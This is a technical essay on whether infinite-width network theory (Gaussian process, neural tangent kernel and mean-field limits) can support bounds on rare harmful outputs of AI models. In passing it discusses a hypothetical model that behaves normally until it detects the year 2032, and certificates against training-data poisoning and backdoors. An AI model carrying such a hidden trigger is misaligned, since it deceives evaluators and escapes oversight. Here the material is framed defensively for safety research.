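# Whether infinite-width network theory can support guarantees about models that learn features

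## What a guarantee would say, and what infinite width means

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. The network's width is the number of neurons in a layer. Exact results about networks of ordinary width are hard to prove because thousands of neurons interact while the network learns. Much of that difficulty goes away if the width grows without bound, and infinite-width theory is the body of theorems about what happens then. Some AI safety researchers would like this kind of theory to support a guarantee that a trained model will almost never do some particular harmful thing. Whether the theory can support such a guarantee depends on what the guarantee would have to include and on which of several infinite-width limits one takes.

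### Networks and how they learn

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every entry of the result. A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero. With two hidden layers the whole network is

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width n is the number of neurons in each. Language models have additional components, but their layers also have a width.

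Before training, every weight is a random number, usually drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, with a typical size of about 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer below. Each neuron adds up n terms from that layer, and the sum of n random terms of mixed sign is roughly √n times the size of a typical term, so weights of this size keep the signal from growing or dying out as it passes through the network.

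Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Gradient descent computes the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the other way. The new weights are θ − η∇ℒ(θ), where θ is all the weights, ℒ is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in their review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Because the starting weights and the batches are both random, a second run of the same procedure gives a different network.

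In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient, and that the obstacle to theory is complexity. They also say the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Although this is a sensible choice for a science, it makes the theory harder to use for guarantees.

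### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts: the event it bounds, the source of randomness, the assumptions, and the size of the bound.

For the event, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* offers a usable template. The centre (ARC for short) is a research group that works on AI alignment. Its example is an AI engineering assistant M that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A second program C, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Let D be a distribution over project descriptions. The quantity to bound is then

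p = probability that C(M(x)) = 1, when x comes from D.

This replaces a vague worry with a number, but the bound covers only what C flags, and only for inputs drawn from D. ARC also admits that nobody yet knows how to build a detector reliable enough for the argument to hold.

Average loss differs from p. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and a harmful answer has a loss of 1. A harmful answer once in a billion inputs then adds a billionth to the average loss, far too little for a training run to register. Under these conventions p can never exceed the average loss, but even an excellent average of 0.01 shows only that p ≤ 1%. A worst-case guarantee is stricter than a bound on either quantity, because it requires that no input triggers C. It matters when an attacker may search for bad inputs. For ordinary use at scale, the relevant quantity is p.

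Many infinite-width theorems hold the input fixed and average over random weights, but when a company releases a model, the weights are fixed and the inputs vary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of average using terms from statistical physics. A quenched average is over inputs to one particular network, and an annealed average is over the choice of weights.

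Two training recipes can have the same probability of failure over runs at every input, yet leave the owner of a single network with very different risks. One recipe might yield a flawless network 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise yield one that fails on every input. Another might yield networks that all fail on a thousandth of inputs, a different thousandth each time. For both recipes, the probability of failure over runs at any given input is 0.001.

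The average failure rate does give some information about a single network. If the failure rate averaged over both weights and inputs is p, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction p/q of networks have a failure rate of q or more. So with an average of one in a billion, one network in a thousand could still fail once in a million uses. The average also has to be over trained networks. The Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as a random draw would give "a terrible estimate" of its catastrophe rate, because training selected its weights.

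A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query x has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability. p is then the average elicitation probability over D.

A theorem can lose its practical force through its assumptions or the size of its bound. Wu and colleagues prove a result about a procedure that estimates a random network's mean output from its weights. For Gaussian inputs, a fixed depth and a polynomial φ, the theorem bounds the estimate's squared error, averaged over random weights, by O(ε²), where ε is a tolerance that the user picks. This means the average squared error is at most some constant times ε² once the width is large enough, but the theorem specifies neither the constant nor the required width. *Mechanistic estimation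 for wide random MLPs*, an Alignment Research Center post about the same work, states that the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width. The researchers also tested the procedure at widths up to 256, where it did well, but this experimental evidence would not certify an untested network.

### What testing alone can establish

The alternative to theory is to run the model many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, then N independent trials produce no failures with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability equals 5% when p ≈ 3/N, so after N trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for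 N above 30.

The rule is discouraging for language models. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed use at billions of queries a day. A clean run of 1,000 queries bounds the rate of harmful answers at 0.3%, which allows up to three million in every billion. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion clean trials, each checked by the detector C. Even then, a model that failed at that rate would average one failure per billion uses, with about a 63% chance of at least one.

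Testing can't distinguish between models whose failure rates are low enough. A billion samples will most likely contain no failures whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters because the inputs a model meets in use can differ from those in testing, which can make a rare failure much more common. Wu and Hilton (2024) make this point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where they call the general task "low probability estimation". If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under D, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of K. With K at a billion, a rate of 10⁻²⁰ stays negligible, but 10⁻¹⁰ could become one in ten.

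Knowledge of a network's structure could in principle get around the sampling limit. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that fires only if three separate conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and roughly three million samples are enough to estimate this, compared with 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An argument from structure therefore has to establish independence or account for any dependence.

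### Inputs nobody has tested

People want theory mostly for the inputs that no test includes. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on that slice and differ elsewhere. Which of these functions a model learns depends on its architecture and how it was trained.

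*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test input looked like 2032, testers in 2025 could run the model indefinitely and see nothing wrong. A bound on p would not necessarily help either, because if D gives such inputs no weight, p can be zero for a dangerous model, and the factor K above is infinite. A theory could add a derivation, from the architecture and the training procedure, of how the network behaves on inputs far from its training data.

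No such derivation can work for every network. As ARC notes, accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. Any workable guarantee has to use some special property of the networks people train, and large width is one candidate.

### Output scale decides which limit a network has

Simon and colleagues defend infinite width by comparing it to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive in the limit of infinitely many particles and then apply to real parcels of gas. But pressure is an average over molecules, and a rare harmful output is not obviously like pressure. Unlike a gas, a network also has more than one natural way to grow, which complicates the comparison.

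Take a network with a single hidden layer,

f(x) = s · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)],

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and s is a fixed output scale. All the weights start at random with a typical size of one. (The factor s does the job that small weights did earlier.) At the start the n terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √n.

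During training, the neurons' effects on the output add up instead of cancelling, because gradient descent pushes each neuron in whichever direction reduces the loss. If every neuron moves by an amount δ, the output changes by about s·n·δ. To learn anything, the network has to change its output by order one, which requires δ ≈ 1/(s·n). The two standard choices of s therefore lead to very different training.

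| | s = 1/√n | s = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√n, so it fades to zero |
| Movement each neuron needs | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| The same at n = 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Effect of squared and higher terms in δ | at most about 1/√n | about 1 |

Each neuron's gradient is proportional to s, so the network with s = 1/n needs a learning rate about n times larger to learn at the same speed.

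The bottom row of the table shows why the 1/√n limit is much easier to analyse. When the squared terms vanish, the output stays linear in the weights throughout training, and the network becomes a kernel method. A kernel K(x, x′) scores the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method applies what it learned at each training input to new inputs in proportion to that score. In this limit the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which does not change from its value at initialisation. Researchers call this the fixed-kernel regime, or lazy training. It is appealing for a guarantee because the kernel and the training data give a formula for the output at any input, including untested ones. However, Lavie and colleagues note that networks in practice often operate far from this limit.

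With s = 1/n the neurons do move, and the limit, called mean-field, tracks the distribution of neurons rather than each one individually. This is a feature-learning limit. Researchers dispute the exact meaning of "feature learning", but Simon and colleagues report agreement on a minimum requirement that the hidden activations for a given input change during training, here by an amount that does not vanish as n grows. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the blanket claim that the kernel limit learns no features, partly because regression with a fixed kernel can still fit complicated functions. It can, but a network in the kernel limit still counts as lazy under the minimal definition.

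Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that a network of this form, with a smooth φ and suitably random starting weights, becomes lazy whenever s·n grows without bound, so 1/n is the critical scale. Simon and colleagues showed that width alone is not the cause when they repeated one of their experiments with just 200 neurons, trained to imitate a target network of three neurons. With an extra factor of 0.1 on the output, the neurons grew and clustered around the three target directions. With a factor of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

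Deeper networks behave in much the same way. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, multiplied a last layer of scale 1/√n by an extra factor α and found the crossover at α of about 1/√n, giving a total scale of about 1/n again. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is the general recipe for keeping features moving in deep networks. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, widened an image classifier from width 64 by the kernel rule and by μP. The two versions trained identically at width 64, but as the width increased, test loss got worse under the kernel rule and better under μP.

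A released model has one width, like the classifier at 64, so it belongs to both families, and its weights don't determine which limit should describe it. Other scalings lie between the two. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) arranges them on a single line using an exponent r, which runs from 0 for the kernel rule to 1/2 for μP. At width n, each hidden activation changes by about n^(r − 1/2) in a training step. Every r below 1/2 gives a lazy network at infinite width, but at finite width the behaviour varies smoothly with r. With r = 0.4 and all constants set to one, the change is about 0.4 at width 10,000, which is too large to call the network lazy, and it would fall to 0.01 only at width 10²⁰.

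## Theorems for networks whose features stay fixed

Theorists can calculate more in the fixed-kernel limit than in any other. For a very wide network with the 1/√n output scale, two kernels and the training data determine the distribution of the trained network's output at every input. One kernel describes the random network before training, and the other describes the effect of training.

### The random network becomes a Gaussian process

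A neuron in the first hidden layer adds up the d entries of the input x, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ²/d. A weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is Gaussian, so the neuron's sums at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and their covariance at inputs x and x′ is

Σ₀(x, x′) = σ² x·x′ / d.

A neuron in the second layer adds up n terms, each of them φ of a first-layer sum times a weight of variance σ²/n. The function φ makes the individual terms non-Gaussian. But the terms are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. Its covariance is

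Σ₁(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance come from Σ₀.

The same step gives Σ₂ from Σ₁, and so on for later layers. At finite width, the neurons of the second layer are not quite independent, because they all take input from the same n first-layer neurons. They share the average of φ(u)φ(v) over those neurons, which converges to its expected value as n grows, by the law of large numbers. In the limit the neurons are therefore independent again, and the central limit theorem applies to the next layer. The output of a network with L hidden layers then has covariance Σ_L.

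A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and this one is the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. Radford Neal proved the case of one hidden layer in his 1995 PhD thesis, and later theorems cover convolutional networks and transformers. (How fast a real network approaches the limit is a separate question, with theorems of its own.)

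For the φ that replaces negative numbers with zero, known as the ReLU, the expectation has a closed form. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, use it in a version that also includes a bias term. Without the bias it is

Σ_ℓ(x, x′) = (σ²/2π) · √(Σ_{ℓ−1}(x, x) Σ_{ℓ−1}(x′, x′)) · (sin β + (π − β) cos β),

where cos β is the correlation between the two inputs at the previous layer. With σ² = 2 the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and only the correlation changes. Two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. This is the kernel's similarity score, and nothing in it depends on the training data.

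### Training with a constant kernel

When gradient descent trains on an example x′, it moves the weights along the gradient of the output at x′. How much this changes the output at another input x depends on the overlap between the two gradients,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to all the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are very small, the output at x changes at the rate

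df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their labels yᵢ. The equation holds for any network, but it is usually hard to solve because Θ depends on the weights and changes along with them.

For one hidden layer and the output scale 1/√n, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′],

an average over the n neurons. Before training, the law of large numbers makes this average nearly the same for every random draw of the weights. During training each neuron moves by about 1/√n, so for a smooth φ each term changes by about 1/√n, and the average changes no more than that. As n grows, both the initial randomness and the later drift disappear.

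The ReLU needs extra care because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron switches on. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) show in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that if every neuron's weights stay within a constant times 1/√n of their starting values, only about √n of the n neurons can switch on or off at a given input.

Deeper networks have a recursion for Θ similar to the one for Σ. It starts from Θ₀ = Σ₀, and each layer adds

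Θ_ℓ(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ(x, x′) + Θ_{ℓ−1}(x, x′) · σ² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)].

Once Θ is constant, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. Write X for all N training inputs together and y for their labels. After training for time t,

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t)) (y − f₀(X)).

The network starts from its random function f₀ and adds a correction for the errors that f₀ makes on the training set. The kernel spreads that correction to other inputs. After long training the exponential vanishes, leaving

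f(x) = f₀(x) + A(x)(y − f₀(X)), with A(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

### Training loss and average loss

The solution implies that if the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix Θ(X, X) is positive, the training loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2ηλt) and so tends to zero. Gradient descent has no such guarantee for networks in general.

Kernel theory also bounds the loss on new inputs. The relevant quantity is B² = yᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y, which measures how complicated the labels are from the kernel's standpoint (setting f₀ aside). It is small when inputs with a high similarity score tend to have the same label. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and changes no faster than the output does, and suppose Θ(x, x) is at most κ². Then for a limit B fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of training set,

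average loss ≤ training loss + 2Bκ/√N + √(ln(1/γ)/2N).

This bound applies to the particular network that training produces, and it averages over inputs, but its size is a problem. At 95% confidence, the last term alone falls to one in a billion only when N reaches about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ training examples. Sharper bounds for zero training loss shrink at roughly 1/N, which is no faster than the 3/N rule for tests that find no failures.

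### Bayesian posterior or spread over initialisations

The exact solution also yields a full distribution for the output at x. The only random part of the solution is f₀, which is a Gaussian process, so f(x) is Gaussian too. Its mean is A(x)y and its variance is

Σ(x, x) − 2A(x)Σ(X, x) + A(x)Σ(X, X)A(x)ᵀ,

where Σ means the NNGP kernel of the whole network. If someone trained thousands of very wide networks from fresh random weights, their outputs at x would have this distribution.

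A Bayesian calculation starts from the same random functions but treats them differently. It takes the NNGP as a prior belief about the unknown function and conditions on the training data, which amounts to keeping only those random functions that already fit the data. The result is again Gaussian, with mean Σ(x, X)Σ(X, X)⁻¹y and variance

Σ(x, x) − Σ(x, X)Σ(X, X)⁻¹Σ(X, x).

The two distributions coincide if gradient descent trains only the last layer, because then Θ equals Σ, but they generally differ if it trains every layer. For example, consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, σ² = 2, and a single training input with label 1. The test input is perpendicular to the training input and has the same length, chosen so that Σ of each input with itself is 1. The NTK of each input with itself is 2, and both Σ and the NTK between the two inputs are 0.32. At the test input, the Bayesian posterior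 has mean 0.32 and variance 0.90, whereas networks with every layer trained have mean 0.16, half the posterior mean, and variance 0.92.

The posterior variance is the smallest variance that any linear correction of f₀ can achieve, so the variance across trained networks is always at least as large. Using the posterior variance in place of real training runs could therefore underestimate a tail probability.

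### The chance of a dangerous output at one input

Suppose the network's output is a danger score, and the catastrophe detector fires when the score exceeds 1. If the predicted mean at some input is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds that threshold with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3 in 10 million. Calculating this probability requires no tests at that input, while estimating it by sampling would require about ten million trained networks.

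Small errors in the inputs change the probability a lot, though. Raising the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.25 makes it 110 times higher, and raising the mean from 0 to 0.1 makes it 12 times higher.

The probability is over starting weights, or over functions drawn from the posterior if the calculation was Bayesian, not over inputs. A company that already has its network can run it at x and see whether the score exceeds 1, so the calculation is useful only for networks not yet trained and inputs not yet tried. Even if the average over the input distribution D were also 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, Markov's inequality would still allow one network in 1,000 to fail on about 0.03% of inputs.

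### From one input to a region of inputs

Checking inputs one at a time does not limit the chance that at least one fails. In an example from Cardelli and colleagues, ten independent inputs are each safe with probability 0.85, so all ten are safe with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A region of images contains infinitely many inputs, so adding up their separate failure probabilities gives no useful bound.

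What helps is that nearby inputs have strongly correlated outputs. For a Gaussian process, the Borell–TIS inequality says that the maximum over a region rarely goes far above its own expected value. If the expected maximum over the region T is m_T and the largest standard deviation at any point in T is σ_T, then

probability that f exceeds 1 anywhere in T ≤ exp(−(1 − m_T)² / 2σ_T²), when m_T < 1.

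With σ_T = 0.2 as before, the bound is about 0.2% if the expected maximum is 0.3 and about 14% if it is 0.6. So how much the bound loosens to cover a region depends mostly on the expected maximum.

Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability that the output drops by more than r anywhere in a cube around a test input. To do this, they bound the expected maximum drop with Dudley's entropy integral, which depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the cube. If the cube has m dimensions, their integral is at least 6.3·s·√m, where s is the largest standard deviation of the difference between the outputs at two points in the cube. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee unless s is below r/(6.3√m). This limit is about 3% of r when the 25 pixels of a small patch vary, and about 0.6% of r when all 784 pixels of a small image vary.

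They tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits. Their Gaussian process was trained on 1,000 images and matches an infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers. For each of three test images, they chose up to five patches and let the pixels in one patch change by up to 0.05 or 0.15. The larger change almost doubled the bounds for some patches but hardly affected others. Refining the constants in the theorem can take time exponential in the input dimension, which is one reason to work with patches. They describe the analysis as exact for Gaussian processes and only approximate for real networks. The probability is again over functions drawn from the posterior, but the event now includes every input in the region.

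### Certificates against poisoned training data

The theory is also used to study attacks on training data. An attacker who alters some training examples can change a model's behaviour, and can even plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. Certifying a prediction means showing that it would stay the same after training on any version of the data the attacker could have produced. This is very hard for ordinary networks because each version of the data leads to a different training run.

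In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) use the NTK to avoid the training runs. An infinitely wide network trained on a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier, with the NTK as its kernel. Training an SVM is a convex optimisation problem, so a set of equations and inequalities fully describes its solutions. Gosch and colleagues add limits on how far the attacker can move each kernel entry, then pass the system to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. The solver searches for the attack that pushes the prediction at a test input furthest towards the wrong class. If the prediction keeps its sign even in the worst case, it is certified.

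They applied this to graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The method certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter the features of every labelled node, and also covers backdoors in which the attacker changes the test input. Because the method bounds each kernel entry separately, the certificate is fairly tight for small changes but looser for large ones.

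In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who flips labels. Here the program needs no approximation, so a failed certificate means a successful attack exists. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation graph with 20 labelled papers, the most robust architecture kept 79% certified accuracy against a single flip, compared with 23% for a plain multilayer perceptron. With four flips, no prediction was certified if the attacker could choose different flips for each test paper. If the attacker had to use the same flips for all test papers, more than 40% of predictions were safe for the graph architectures compared. The calculation is NP-hard and is limited to graphs of about this size.

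Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for standard image collections. They regularise the SVM so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. With two classes, a prediction is then a vote in which each training example's label is weighted by the example's similarity to the test input, and the best attack is to flip the most influential labels first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they certified some predictions after 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training data. An earlier method that uses no knowledge of how the classifiers learn certified none beyond 500.

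However, the network in the CIFAR-10 test had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and its inputs were features from a separate, pretrained network called SimCLR. Most of the image recognition happened in SimCLR, whose training the kernel theory doesn't describe. The certificate covers only the simple classifier on top, and it assumes that the attacker did not alter the images themselves.

For a finite network, all three certificates rely on the same estimate, that the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln n/√n with probability approaching one. If the constant were one, the gap at width 10,000 would be about 0.09. The certificate holds for the finite network only on predictions whose margin is larger than the gap, and nobody has given the constant for a network in practical use. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that their guarantees hold in expectation over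 initialisations, whereas most certificates apply to one fixed set of weights.

| Result | What it bounds | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian tail at one input | Chance that the output exceeds a threshold | Starting weights, or functions from the posterior |
| Region bound of Cardelli and colleagues | Chance of a large drop anywhere in the region | Functions from the posterior |
| Poisoning certificates | Whether any allowed attack changes a prediction | Every allowed training set; also starting weights at finite width |
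| Kernel generalisation bound | Average loss over inputs | The training sample |

Only the generalisation bound constrains p, the failure rate of a particular network over random inputs, and it is far too loose for rare events.

### Small changes that flip the output

Other theorems about the same networks count against worst-case guarantees. They concern adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that flip the sign of the output.

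Even a random linear function has adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input that flip the sign of the output. Let f(x) = w·x, where the entries of w have a typical size of 1/√d and x has length √d. The output is then about 1 and the gradient w also has length about 1, so moving x slightly more than 1 against the gradient is usually enough to flip the sign. That distance is about 1/√d of the length of x, which for an image with 784 pixels is 1/28, or less than 4%. Moving x the same distance in a random direction would change the output by only about 1/28.

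Random ReLU networks are close enough to linear around a typical input for this reasoning to apply. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient finds an adversarial perturbation of size ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes the narrowing condition for two-layer networks and shows that one gradient step is enough, provided the width is less than exponential in d.

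In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to networks of any fixed depth whose widths are polynomial in one another. With probability at least 1 − γ, a perturbation of relative size c√(ln(1/γ)/d) is enough, although c grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that a random ReLU network whose depth is a suitable power of d computes a nearly constant function, so some limit on depth is unavoidable.

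These theorems exclude exponentially wide networks, so they don't strictly cover the infinite-width limit. But a first-order calculation with the limiting Gaussian process gives the same answer. At an input of length √d, the process's output and gradient are both typically about one in size.

Wang and colleagues show that networks remain vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations after lazy training. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of norm 1, where each neuron's weights end within C/√n of their starting values for some constant C. With high probability over the starting weights, every such network has a robust error of at least 0.9, meaning that an attacker can make it misclassify at least 90% of inputs with perturbations of size about 1/√d. The result holds for any training method that keeps the weights this close to their starting values, including adversarial training,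 which trains on perturbed inputs.

Their theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). If the constants in these limits are one, the range is empty at d = 784, where the lower limit is almost nine million and the upper limit is about 140. No width qualifies until d reaches roughly three million. The theorem therefore covers very high-dimensional inputs, and the evidence for smaller ones comes from experiments.

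Wang and colleagues trained networks of width 1,000 to 100,000 to tell handwritten zeros from ones, all with test error below 1%. The smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction shrank like 1/√d, as in the theorem. They also used adversarial training with a cap on how far each neuron could move. Accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero when the cap was just below about 25/√n, but the networks withstood every attack in the test when it was slightly higher. This suggests that the weakness comes from lazy training and that networks whose features move can avoid it, although withstanding one type of attack doesn't prove robustness.

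At least for these networks, the results rule out a guarantee that covers every input near a typical one. But p could still be small. The dangerous direction is only one of d, so random inputs may rarely land on a bad perturbation, even though an attacker finds one in a single step.

### What a fixed kernel is slow to learn

A fixed kernel also limits what a network can learn from a reasonable amount of data. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at k hidden positions. Predicting the label requires knowing all k positions, because getting even one wrong makes the prediction no better than guessing.

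With the random starting function set aside, a kernel method's prediction is always a weighted sum of N fixed functions, one for each training input:

f(x) = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + c_NΘ(x, x_N).

The labels affect only the weights c. There are M = d!/(k!(d − k)!) possible parities, and over uniformly random inputs any two of them are uncorrelated. Geometrically, they are M vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and the predictions lie in a space of at most N dimensions. The squared lengths of the M vectors' projections onto that space add up to at most N. The squared error, averaged over all the possible parities, is therefore at least

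1 − N/M.

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For d = 100 and k = 10, M is about 1.7 × 10¹³, so a kernel method needs almost nine trillion examples to halve that error. If k grows with d, for instance like log d, the number of examples needed grows faster than any power of d. Yet for d = 100, slightly more than 100 random examples are enough to find the hidden positions by solving a system of linear equations.

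The argument applies to every fixed kernel, however wide or deep the network behind it. A kernel can do well on some parities only by doing worse on others. A plain multilayer perceptron with Gaussian weights treats all input positions alike, so every parity of the same size is equally hard for it to learn. Convolutional networks are biased towards patterns among neighbouring positions. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that, when the target function is local, infinitely wide convolutional networks can overcome the usual explosion in the amount of data needed. But the designer has to choose this bias before training, because the kernel can't acquire it from the data.

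This limitation could cause a safety guarantee to rule out a harmful behaviour that the real network can learn. Suppose the behaviour depends on a parity of ten features. A fixed-kernel calculation might correctly show that a lazy network would not learn it from the available data. But if the real network can learn which features matter, it might learn the behaviour from the same data.

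## Theorems for infinitely wide networks that learn features

When the output is scaled by 1/n, the neurons keep moving during training however wide the network gets, so the network can learn which features matter. Theorists can also describe this limit exactly, but with equations for how the neurons move rather than a formula for the output. Most theorems about this limit concern training loss and average error.

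### A network as a distribution of neurons

Write the contribution of one neuron as σ(x; θ) = aφ(w·x), where θ stands for the neuron's weights a and w together. A network with one hidden layer and the output scale 1/n is then an average over its neurons,

f(x) = (1/n) · [σ(x; θ₁) + … + σ(x; θₙ)].

Reordering the neurons changes nothing, so the output depends only on what share of them have each setting of the weights. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, therefore replace the list of neurons with a probability distribution ρ over θ. The output becomes

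f_ρ(x) = ∫ σ(x; θ) ρ(dθ).

A network of width n corresponds to n equal lumps of probability, while an infinitely wide one can have a smooth ρ.

To see how training moves ρ, take the squared loss ℒ = E[(f(x) − y)²], averaged over the data. Its gradient with respect to the weights of neuron i is (2/n)∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where

Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f_ρ(x) − y) σ(x; θ)]

measures how closely a neuron's contribution lines up with the network's current error. A learning rate proportional to n cancels the 1/n, so with very small steps every neuron moves at velocity −2∇Ψ(θ; ρ). The neurons affect each other only through the error they share. They also never appear or vanish, so the density at any point changes only by flow in and out:

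∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, derived the same kind of limit for other convex losses.

Because f_ρ is linear in ρ, the loss is a convex function of ρ and has no bad local minima in the space of all distributions. Training can still fail to reach a global minimum, because it changes ρ only by moving neurons continuously through parameter space, and the neurons can get stuck before the loss is minimized.

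Mei and colleagues, for example, trained 800 neurons to tell apart two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads, using a φ that first falls and then rises. The loss became small from one starting spread of the weights but stayed high from another. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, including the failure to learn.

### Which scalings let a deep network learn features

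Every weight matrix in a deep network can have its own starting size and learning rate, so there are many ways to take the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified all the rules that set these quantities as powers of the width n. They excluded rules that make the activations or the output blow up, or that leave the output unchanged throughout training. They proved that under any remaining rule, either the last hidden layer changes by an amount that does not vanish as n grows, or the network trains by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

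The proof assumes that φ is tanh or a smoothed ReLU and that the number of training steps stays fixed as n grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's gradient before using it. For these optimisers, a nonlinear "operator" regime replaces the kernel regime.

Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel limit, pretraining gives no better starting point for a new task than random weights do. This matters for language models, which developers pretrain on general text and then fine-tune.

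The usual way of initialising a network also leads to the kernel limit, and we can see why from a single gradient step. Let x be the activations entering the last hidden layer, v the output weights, η the learning rate and n the width. Ignoring the activation function's derivative φ′, the step changes the layer's weight matrix by an amount proportional to η v xᵀ. On the next forward pass, this changes the layer's neurons by about η v (x·x) and the output by about η (v·v)(x·x). Here x·x is of order n, because it is a sum of n squares of order one.

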